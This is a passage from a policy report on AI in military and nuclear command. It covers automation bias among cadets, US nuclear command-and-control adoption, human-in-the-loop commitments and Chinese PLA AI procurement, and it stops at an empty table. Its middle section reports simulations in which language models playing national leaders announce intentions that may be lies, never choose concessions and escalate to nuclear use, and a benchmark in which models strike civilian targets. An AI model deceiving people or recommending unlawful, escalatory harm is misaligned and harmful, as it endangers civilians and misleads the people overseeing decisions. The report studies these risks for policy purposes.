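In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, and the public 9.0%. These are percentages of all such rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

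The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference.

Cadets showed about as much algorithm aversion as the public, rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds compared with 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate the distrust, because Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only when someone changed their answer. A cadet who was right from the start had nothing to change, and the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

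The researchers also caution that the study cannot prove West Point's teaching about AI caused the difference. Older officers and sergeants might do better or worse than the cadets. The experiment covered only mistakes in which people follow bad advice, so it could not show whether they would overlook a threat because the software had raised no alarm. A cadet's good judgement also does not help much if standing procedures call for more trust in a system than it deserves.

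The test may also have been too easy, because the AI's advice was wrong about half the time, which should make anyone cautious. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate. An officer who has just approved 400 correct targets in a row is in a harder position than the cadets were, especially when working at the speed at which Maven processed targets in the war with Iran.

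In a tabletop exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran for their 2023 study of AI in nuclear command, players trusted human advice more than machine advice. The cadets showed no such preference. People may be warier of machines when nuclear weapons are involved, or attitudes may have changed since 2023. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of an imaginary crisis, so it is better for studying how people reason than for measuring how often they make mistakes.

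Too little trust in automated systems can be as deadly as too much. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Language models as national leaders

DASH tested AI on tactical problems that last an hour. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested it on nuclear crises between two superpowers, with a language model playing the leader of each side. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each rival and one against itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

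On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, publicly announced its intentions and then privately chose an action. The announcement could be a lie. Both sides moved at the same time and chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

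Nuclear threats appeared in every game. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, the university's summary of the study, states that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. In Payne's paper, the 95% is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which can mean no more than raising an alert. The figures for actual use are lower but still remarkable:

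| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games that reached a strategic nuclear threat | Games that reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. In two, a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn.

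Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal gesture to surrender. No model chose one in any game, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treated every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

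Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. But testing GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have made it look restrained, and perhaps too restrained.

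The games are weak evidence of how often an AI would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. There were only 21, and each ended with a winner, so conceding may have looked like losing. Because no one dies in a simulation, human players might also take risks that a president would not, but the tournament had no human players for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That finding makes it harder to attribute all of the models' aggression to the rules of Payne's game.

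In 2025, Drinkall tested whether models would choose unlawful or very harmful targets. The study ran 90 simulated crises across three regions with older models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. It counted attacks on civilian objects, which the laws of war prohibit, and gave each strike a value for its expected civilian casualties.

All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short test would have made the models look safer than they were.

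Drinkall does not claim that these rates predict the behaviour of systems adapted for military use. Scale AI has adapted an earlier version of Llama 3 into Defense Llama, which is meant to generate courses of action. The adaptation could have made the model more or less careful about civilians. The benchmark can only show that models differ enough to need checking, so a headquarters that changes models often to save money would have to test each new one.

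### Leaders and advisers

One objection to both studies is that no military proposes to let a language model run a country. A model playing a head of state has goals, an enemy and the power to act, whereas a staff tool answers questions from an officer, who can ignore it. Payne agrees that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," as he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But militaries already use these models in decision support, where they advise human strategists and shape their discussions. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI that builds on the King's research, likewise predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation.

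That reply shows that the question matters, but the games do not settle it, because choosing an action is a different task from listing options. A model that never concedes when playing a leader might still include concessions when an officer asks for every reasonable option. It might also omit them or make them look weak, which a hurried staff could easily miss. Researchers could test this by giving human teams the same crisis with and without an AI adviser and comparing the options they discuss. Payne's games did not include such teams.

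The objection also becomes weaker as software takes over more of the work. If an officer has time to read only the top three plans, software that tends to rank aggressive plans highly may influence the decision almost as much as software that chooses the plan itself.

### Problems with no answer key

The case for AI in planning is strongest where people can check the result. The DASH tools were fast and produced more options, and both results can be measured. Much of a strike plan can also be checked against facts, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel. AI has gone further in summarising than in planning. Transportation Command used AI summaries for real work during the war with Iran, but it published no error rate.

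AI has not been shown to have sound judgement in a rare crisis. There have been few nuclear crises, each was different, and experts still disagree about which decisions in them were wise, so nobody can mark a model's advice as 97% correct. Ohlund said after the July 2026 experiment that DASH was moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". The Air Force will need another way to score answers to those problems.

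Better wargames might help. In November 2025 the Air Force asked companies for games in which AI agents represent "every entity" and play against each other or against people. But *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, said a year later that the confusion of war was "not something we really know how to incorporate". He thought AI personas of commanders might solve this problem. Personas of Chinese commanders would be hard to check, because China has not fought a major regional war recently.

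The Air Force plans to use the same AI tools for the American side and the simulated enemy. If the tools have a blind spot, a plan may win the wargame only because the simulated enemy shares that blind spot.

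## AI in American nuclear command and control

The United States has used software to detect missile launches since the Cold War, but it has been slow to bring machine learning into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Few projects are publicly known, and most of those are at an early stage. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" to the Department of Defense's other priorities. AI could still influence nuclear decisions through conventional systems, which would supply much of a president's information in a crisis.

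### Stated policy

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, sent the Senate a written statement that Hays quotes. Cotton wrote that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that it needed advanced computing platforms at several levels of secrecy and data scientists who knew AI. He also saw opportunities to move towards "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". He said a person would stay in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

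The statement counts as stated interest on the adoption ladder. The command is still looking for data scientists and computers, so it is probably not close to fielding much AI.

Three months earlier, Congress had declared in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Its examples were the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle "requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. That principle covers only the execution of an order, whereas Cotton's promise also covers the information that leads to the order.

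Neither text specifies which software to allow. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, brought together 30 specialists from government, universities and research institutes. Its summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), reports that the United States had no known guidance or metrics for assessing a proposal to add AI to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and no agreed way to compare such a proposal with a simpler change that might achieve the same thing.

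Experts disagree about how far AI has already been integrated into nuclear command and control. Scharre and Depp think the Pentagon is concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though they say work on nuclear uses has not stopped. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing to integrate AI tools" into both conventional and nuclear command. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which published both articles, and Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years.

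Some of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. The specialists at the workshop agreed that AI was already part of early warning, but they mostly described software with hand-written rules. Shanahan's claim is still hard to reconcile with Cotton's statement, which Shanahan quotes later in the same article without the passage about the nuclear systems architecture. Kimball's "racing" fits conventional command much better than nuclear command, and he names no nuclear programme in his article. Scharre and Depp's judgement best fits the known projects.

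### The five functions

The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* lists five functions of NC3, and AI has gone furthest in the first.

**Detection and warning.** Hays traces the automation back to the SAGE air defence network. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a group of radars designed in the mid-1950s, also relied on computers to filter out clutter that human operators could not have sorted unaided. By the 1970s, software was picking out the heat of missile exhaust in satellite data. Rule-based software, which does not use machine learning, is now in operational use to combine warning data from several command centres.

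Newer methods are at earlier stages. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. The Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with algorithms that distinguish missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings.

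In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". It would combine data from many sensors into a continuously updated picture of missile and space threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, quotes the unit's complaint that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". Bids were due on 24 September, so at the time of the request the unit had stated its interest but not yet awarded a contract.

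**Adaptive planning.** If an attack destroys missiles assigned to 50 targets, planners have to decide which of those targets still matter and which surviving weapons can reach them. Hays suggests that AI could combine satellite, radar and signals data to estimate within minutes what has survived. The workshop's participants rated planning and targeting as higher-risk uses because both depend on large amounts of data about the adversary, some of which may be theory rather than fact.

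In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said the United States would concentrate on "rationally employable, limited options", according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Adding such options may soon give planners more plans to write and keep current, which would make software more attractive. So far, however, there is only stated interest in using AI for nuclear planning.

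**Conferencing.** When the president and advisers confer, AI could in principle model how a crisis might escalate, simulate an adversary's reactions and point out options that people have missed. Hays compares this to a wargame that runs in nearly real time. This use, too, is only a stated interest, and the workshop's participants could not tell whether the United States was considering generative AI (models that produce text or images) for NC3 at all. The language models in Payne's crisis games never chose a concession, so such a tool would need careful testing before anyone used it to suggest options.

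**Receiving and executing orders.** AI could reroute orders around broken links and detect intruders in the network. NC3 cybersecurity is the only example of continuing nuclear work that Scharre and Depp give, but they do not say how far it has gone. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has a research effort to develop software agents that defend critical military networks.

The military is also buying new hardware that could later use AI. In July 2025 the Space Force awarded $2.8 billion for the first two satellites of a new nuclear communications system. Hays describes the system's design as modular and open to future machine learning. The satellites are at the contract stage, and any use of AI on them is still only a stated interest.

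AI is poorly suited to permissive action links, the locks on most American nuclear weapons and the last safeguard in nuclear command and control. Software might help authenticate an order, but designers made these locks partly to slow the process and leave time for a human check, so speeding them up would remove some of their value.

**Managing forces.** Maintenance is the least controversial use. AI would search years of repair records for the ageing Minuteman III missiles to find parts that are likely to fail. A technician can inspect each part before replacing it, usually without time pressure. Workshop participants agreed that AI carried little risk here and could make the weapons safer. They discussed this use in general terms, so it counts only as stated interest.

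| NC3 function | Use of AI | Stage of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and warning | Hand-written rules that identify launches and combine data | Use in operations |
| Detection and warning | Machine learning to reduce false missile tracks | Development for the Space Force in 2024 |
| Detection and warning | Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Stated interest, with a request for bids |
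| Adaptive planning | Estimating surviving forces, revising strike plans | Stated interest |
| Conferencing | Modelling escalation and options | Stated interest |
| Receiving and executing orders | Cybersecurity of NC3 | Under way, stage unknown |
| Managing forces | Predicting which parts will fail | Stated interest |

Since much of NC3 is secret, some of these uses may be further along than the table shows.

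### What a second alarm is worth

Better software seems most obviously useful in early warning, since false alarms are dangerous and AI might remove some of them. But the arithmetic is less simple because attacks are so rare, as the following invented figures illustrate.

Suppose a real attack is under way in 1 of every 10 million scans of the sky. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 scans when there is no attack. Over 10 million scans, it will very probably catch the one real attack, but it will also give about 1,000 false alarms. An officer who sees an alarm and knows nothing else should therefore put the chance of a real attack at about 1 in 1,000.

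A second sensor that is equally accurate but makes its mistakes for unrelated reasons would repeat one of the first sensor's false alarms only once in 10,000 times, so 10 million scans would produce on average 0.1 false double alarms. Both sensors would catch a real attack about 98% of the time. With 0.98 real double alarms for every 0.1 false ones, the chance that a double alarm signals a real attack rises to about 91%.

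The United States confirms a missile warning with a second kind of sensor, a practice called dual phenomenology, because different sensors are prone to different errors. Reflected sunlight may look like a missile's exhaust to an infrared satellite, but radar will not detect it. Space debris, which may cause a false alarm on radar, gives off no launch heat for the satellite to detect.

The benefit disappears if both sensors share the same error. If everything that fools the first also fools the second, the second alarm adds no information and the chance stays at 0.1%. Even a little overlap does a lot of damage:

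| Alarms | Real attacks flagged per 10 million scans | False warnings | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Two sensors, unrelated errors | 0.98 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Two sensors, 1% of errors shared | 0.98 | 10 | 9% |
| Two sensors, all errors shared | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Machine learning could make attack warnings more or less reliable. If new software cut each sensor's false alarms from 1,000 to 100 and the remaining errors were unrelated, simultaneous alarms from both sensors would indicate a real attack with 99.9% probability. But the sensors might share errors if one company trained the software for both on the same simulated launches. If 10 of each sensor's 100 false alarms occurred on both at once, simultaneous alarms would indicate a real attack only about 9% of the time, compared with 91% before the new software, even though each sensor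 would produce a tenth as many false alarms.

Testing each sensor separately would miss this problem. A single program that combines both data streams carries a similar risk, because a fault in it can affect all of its output even if the sensors are independent. The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 began in computers rather than in sensors.

The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which nobody knows. If a severe crisis made an attack 100 times more likely, the chance of a real attack after one alarm would be 9% instead of 0.1%. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context to judge whether the launch is a threat. In this example, context matters about as much as sensor quality.

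Waiting for both alarms also weakens the "always" side of the always/never requirement, because officers will miss 2% of real attacks instead of 1%.

### Old parts, certification and missing data

Falling model prices have done little to make NC3 easier to change. The workshop's participants thought much of it was not modern enough to run AI in operations. Many of its parts began as analogue equipment, and a learning program needs digital data and a computer to run on. NC3 also includes more than 200 programs of record, by the workshop's count, and Shanahan says the Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems. An engineer connecting a new tool to several of these may have to deal with a different office, contractor and data format for each.

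A system with a nuclear role may also need nuclear certification, a formal process to ensure that it performs exactly as intended, without adding any error, ambiguity or vulnerability to nuclear command, even in a crisis or under attack. The infrared warning satellites and the satellites that carry nuclear orders are certified. The rules are classified, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how they would apply to a machine-learning model.

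Some of the difficulty is statistical. If a program runs 30,000 realistic tests without a false alarm, its testers can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 1 in 10,000. To show a rate below 1 in 10 million, they would need about 30 million tests without a false alarm. Engineers can also look for evidence of reliability by reading a program's hand-written rules, but they can't do this with a trained model. If the developer retrains the model, the testers arguably have to start again.

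Accreditation of the Army's new command system has instead moved towards continuous approval. That suits software that changes every month, but such software would be hard to reconcile with a promise that a nuclear system will behave exactly as it did when it was certified.

The tests also have to resemble a real attack. Agahi suggests that software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, which are available from plenty of missile tests and space launches. A model can learn from these signatures to recognize a missile, but not a large nuclear attack with hundreds of launches, jamming and perhaps some sensors already destroyed, because no one has ever recorded one.

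Attitudes are another obstacle. Participants with government experience said people were unwilling to take risks with NC3. Some thought older leaders would be less likely to trust AI, while others thought leaders often accepted it more readily than the people below them. Neither group had data to support its view.

### Indirect routes

Modernisation will weaken some of these barriers. As engineers replace analogue equipment with digital systems, they add the data streams and computers that AI needs. The workshop's participants saw this as a chance to decide where AI belongs before the new designs are fixed. Otherwise, contractors may make those decisions separately for each upgrade.

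The new satellites present a more immediate problem. The United States is adding large numbers of smaller satellites to its older warning satellites, because a few big ones are easy targets. According to Hays, the military is deploying networks that may contribute to NC3 faster than it can decide how to certify them. An alert from the older infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. It is much less clear how much weight officers should give a track that software has assembled from a dozen uncertified satellites of varying quality.

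AI could also enter nuclear command and control through Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's plan to connect the services' networks. CJADC2 is intended for conventional operations, but Hays considers its main tools, including automated threat detection and real-time information sharing, directly relevant to nuclear forces. Conventional and nuclear command systems also share equipment. For example, the satellites certified to carry nuclear orders are used mostly for conventional communications. In the architecture Hays envisages, AI would decide which radar follows which missile, and an interceptor at one site could fire using data from another site.

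Interceptor crews and nuclear warning staff can sensibly share radar data on missiles, but they can tolerate different amounts of error. If software mistakes debris for a warhead, an interceptor crew may waste an expensive missile, whereas the same mistake in a warning to the president could contribute to a nuclear war. A program tuned for missile defence might reasonably accept more false tracks than a nuclear warning system should.

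AI can also influence a nuclear decision without being connected to NC3 systems. Suppose Maven's vision model labels vehicles on a road in a nuclear-armed country as mobile missile launchers. An analyst with 200 other detections to check accepts the label. A language model summarises the day's reports and writes that the country is dispersing its missiles. An adviser repeats this to the president, who takes it as a sign that an attack is coming. This could happen even if every certified NC3 system worked as designed and none contained machine learning.

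Shanahan thinks this kind of indirect influence is almost certain, and worries that decision-makers may not know AI shaped what they were told. He wants leaders to require disclosure whenever someone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. This is sensible and would take little effort, but a summary can pass through several offices before it reaches a nuclear planner, and each would have to pass the disclosure on.

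### Limited use or restraint

Few people in this debate want AI to make launch decisions. They disagree about whether it should help people make them.

In *AI in the nuclear fight?*, Peters (2026) argues that AI could help leaders "understand escalation pathways", but that responsible states cannot cede the decision to use nuclear weapons to a computer. Agahi argues for using AI in early warning because satellites and radars may collect more data than analysts can process in a crisis, and software could bring the important parts together. It could also recognise unusual readings from a faulty sensor, which would be valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

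Hays adds that AI could improve communications and maintenance, and thinks the United States should build it into NC3 as long as it is strictly certified and under human control. The workshop's participants favoured narrower uses, and thought AI was most useful where the stakes were low, success was easy to measure, real data existed and people could check the result.

Supporters of using AI can point out that the present system is not safe either. Human operators get tired and computers already fail, so refusing better software also has risks. This is a good argument for tools that find broken sensors, but a weaker one for tools that interpret an adversary's intentions, because there is little evidence that they would do this better than people.

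Shanahan argues for restraint. He accepts AI for warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research, but thinks there is perhaps no better case for applying the precautionary principle than nuclear operations. He worries that if several models feed one another, a small mistake in one may grow as it passes through the rest, and that no simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear system in a real crisis. He considers language models too brittle and opaque for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions, and he thinks AI agents pose "enormous risks".

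A year later, in *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) told an audience in Washington that progress in AI had only made these risks worse. He thought the greatest danger might come from AI changing what commanders believe, rather than from anyone giving it authority over the weapons.

Limiting AI in NC3 would not remove every danger. Shanahan also warns that AI could help a state find the mobile missile launchers and submarines that other states rely on to survive a first strike. A government that feared losing them might be tempted to fire first. A state that cannot see its rival's software may also assume that the rival has automated its launches, and that suspicion could create a similar temptation.

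Both sides say they want to give leaders more time. AI might process a warning faster and leave the president longer to think, or it might speed up the whole crisis until everyone feels pressed to act. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and confirming the warning and assembling the conference take ten. If AI halves those ten minutes, the president has 25 minutes instead of 20. A policy of waiting to see whether the missiles are real before retaliating would provide hours, without any new software. That policy has risks, since an attack could destroy many of the US missiles in silos and perhaps kill the president. Still, the time it would provide shows why the workshop recommended comparing AI with other ways of gaining time, and why Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

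Agahi cites the strike on the school in Minab as evidence of what can go wrong when people rely on AI without checking the underlying intelligence. AI's role in that strike remains unclear, so the strike is better evidence about unchecked intelligence than about reliance on AI. Failing to check intelligence would also matter in a nuclear crisis, when people would have even less time to do so.

### International statements

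Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have made joint public statements about human control of nuclear weapons.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared in a UN working paper that they would keep people involved in and in control of every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. They called this long-standing policy. Shanahan notes that the statement does not mention AI.

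The State Department originally put nearly the same words into its declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which it invited other governments to endorse. The final version does not refer to nuclear weapons.

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, call it a valuable first step. The commitment covers much less than the 2022 statement. A system in which AI assessed the warning, chose the targets and recommended an attack would comply with it, as long as a person made the final decision.

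The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025. Its non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of whole nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

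The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine against as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The committee vote in November had been 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

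China, India and Pakistan did not vote against the resolution. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that all "nuclear weapons states" either abstained or opposed it, so China must have abstained. India and Pakistan presumably did too, but the phrase sometimes means only the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and neither is one of them.

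| State | Joint statement on human control | Vote on the 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 and 2024 | Against |
| Britain | 2022 | Against |
| France | 2022 | Against |
| China | 2024 | Abstained |
| Russia | None of these | Against |
| Israel | None of these | Against |
| North Korea | None of these | Against |
| India | None of these | Presumably abstained |
| Pakistan | None of these | Presumably abstained |

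The three states that had already declared the principle of human control were not necessarily rejecting it when they voted against the resolution. The text opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which a nuclear-armed state may reject whatever it thinks about AI. It also asks states to publish policies and provide information about how they carry them out, neither of which the earlier statements required. A separate resolution on military AI in general passed by 167 votes to 5 on the same day. Britain and France did not oppose it, while the United States and Russia opposed both resolutions.

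On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons, and warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observed in November 2026 that governments readily disavow a machine that launches weapons by itself but have not formally committed to renouncing one. It is still fairly hopeful about an agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and AI may be one of the few nuclear subjects on which China and the United States could still make progress. Perry World House rejects the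 common objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy, arguing that the pace that matters is how fast militaries can absorb AI, which is slow. The state of American NC3 supports this argument, although conventional systems such as Maven have spread much faster.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

The American commitment to keep a human in the loop applies to actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision, so its scope depends heavily on what counts as "critical". It clearly covers an officer who confirms a missile warning. It is less certain whether it covers an analyst who accepts a label in Maven, or a program that selects which of 500 reports reach the morning briefing.

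A human in the loop also protects much more against a machine that acts wrongly than against one that wrongly leaves something out. In the early-warning example, a filter might remove 990 of the 1,000 false alarms and leave an officer to examine the other ten. The officer must approve each warning before it goes further. But if the filter also removes the warning of the one real attack, the officer never sees it and no one acts on it.

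It is also unclear how much the person must be able to do. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) raises the case of leaders who depend on AI assessments because events are moving too fast to manage without them. These leaders would still make the decision, but they could not check the assessments behind it. The workshop's participants mentioned research in which people followed a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to, and worried that officers who rely on software would gradually lose the ability to judge without it.

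The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, wants governments to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are regular independent examinations of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental or unauthorised use. Reviewers have often assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that testing can validate them, but AI may undermine both assumptions. Reviewers could at least list where AI is already used, including in the conventional systems that supply information for nuclear decisions.

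Kimball's proposals are also aimed at other governments. They include regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and technical talks about automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Verification would be difficult because satellites cannot show whether a person or a program wrote the assessment a president reads, and no nuclear state is likely to let a rival inspect its command software. Other states would therefore find it hard to rely on even a sincere promise of human control.

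## AI in Chinese command systems

Far less is public about military command in China than in the United States. China publishes no audits like those of the US Army's new command system, and its officers rarely tell journalists what went wrong in a test. Outsiders rely on official papers, Chinese technical journals, procurement notices and US government assessments. These sources show the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, trying out AI for a wide range of tasks in conventional command. They contain little information about how well the AI works, and less about nuclear command.

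### What each kind of evidence can prove

Official newspapers set out the position that China's leaders have approved. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of articles a year that gave a human commander the final say over AI-enabled operations rose 3.4-fold, from 45 to 153, while the number about AI rose 2.6-fold, from 967 to 2,513. Lim takes this as evidence of what the institution has committed itself to, not of what officers privately believe, and the article counts don't show what the officers' software does.

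Technical journals are less uniform. In a 2026 issue of *China Military Science*, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, argued that algorithms should produce the best plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. This account comes from *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Zhu's proposal is hard to reconcile with the *PLA Daily*'s position, unless Zhu meant only small, fast decisions.

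A journal article or patent shows that researchers take an idea seriously, but not that anyone has built it. Some performance claims are also weak. In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University announced that their system, which uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They said human planners would need 48 hours, according to a Reuters review carried by The Jerusalem Post. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, barely enough time to read one, so the comparison cannot be with careful human planning.

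Procurement notices are better evidence of intent, because a buyer has to specify what it wants and expects to pay for it. But they still describe only what the buyer hopes to get, and the most secret purchases never appear in them.

US government assessments can draw on classified intelligence, which readers cannot check, and officials often have a policy to defend. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation with a classified annex. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the committees had "moderate confidence" that visits to the AI company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) by people associated with a Chinese military cyber unit showed a channel between the company and the unit. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed, and their chairmen want to restrict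 Chinese models in the United States. The committees' account of PLA purchasing records is more useful because it describes specific documents.

### Thousands of small requests

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University has published two large studies of what the PLA buys. The September 2025 study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, covers 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. China's established defence companies were the leading suppliers, but newer suppliers and research institutions also played a substantial part. According to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US*, the study covers 1,560 suppliers, of which 338 won more than one award. The other 1,222, or 78%, won only one, which looks more like many separate trials than a few big programmes.

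*Harnessed Lightning*, an older CSET study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, analysed 343 AI contracts from 2020. It used a different method to select contracts, so comparing the two totals cannot show how fast purchases have grown.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined an earlier step in the process, using more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. Dividing the 2,857 awards by these requests would not show what share of its requests the PLA fills, because the awards in one set may not answer the requests in the other.

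For strategic command, PLA units wanted software that would collect news, social media and business data and predict unrest or political tension. One request was for help planning a response to "major international and domestic events". For tactical command, units asked for a system that would match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and another that would control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking objects such as camouflaged soldiers, ships seen by several sensors, and submarines in sonar data. A few were for assessing damage after a strike.

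Most budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems and think the PLA was mainly experimenting. US Transportation Command got useful apps even faster, but a prototype usually needs much more work before it can be fielded. The AI tools in the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control were only starting to reach ordinary units 15 months after the first contract.

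The PLA publishes these requests partly to attract companies it has not worked with before. The requests omit secret work by established contractors, so they may exaggerate how experimental Chinese military AI is. They have also disappeared from the internet, and CSET does not cite them individually because they are sensitive, so others cannot easily check its findings.

### DeepSeek on closed networks

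Since early 2025, PLA buyers have repeatedly asked for open-weight models by name. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of military procurement notices, since the PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 a day, or some 4.5 million in six months. In its own review of 2025 records, Reuters found a dozen tenders for DeepSeek-based tools and only one that named Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

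Later documents name more models. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe several from 2024 and 2025, and the House investigation adds some from 2026:

| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models or chips named | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
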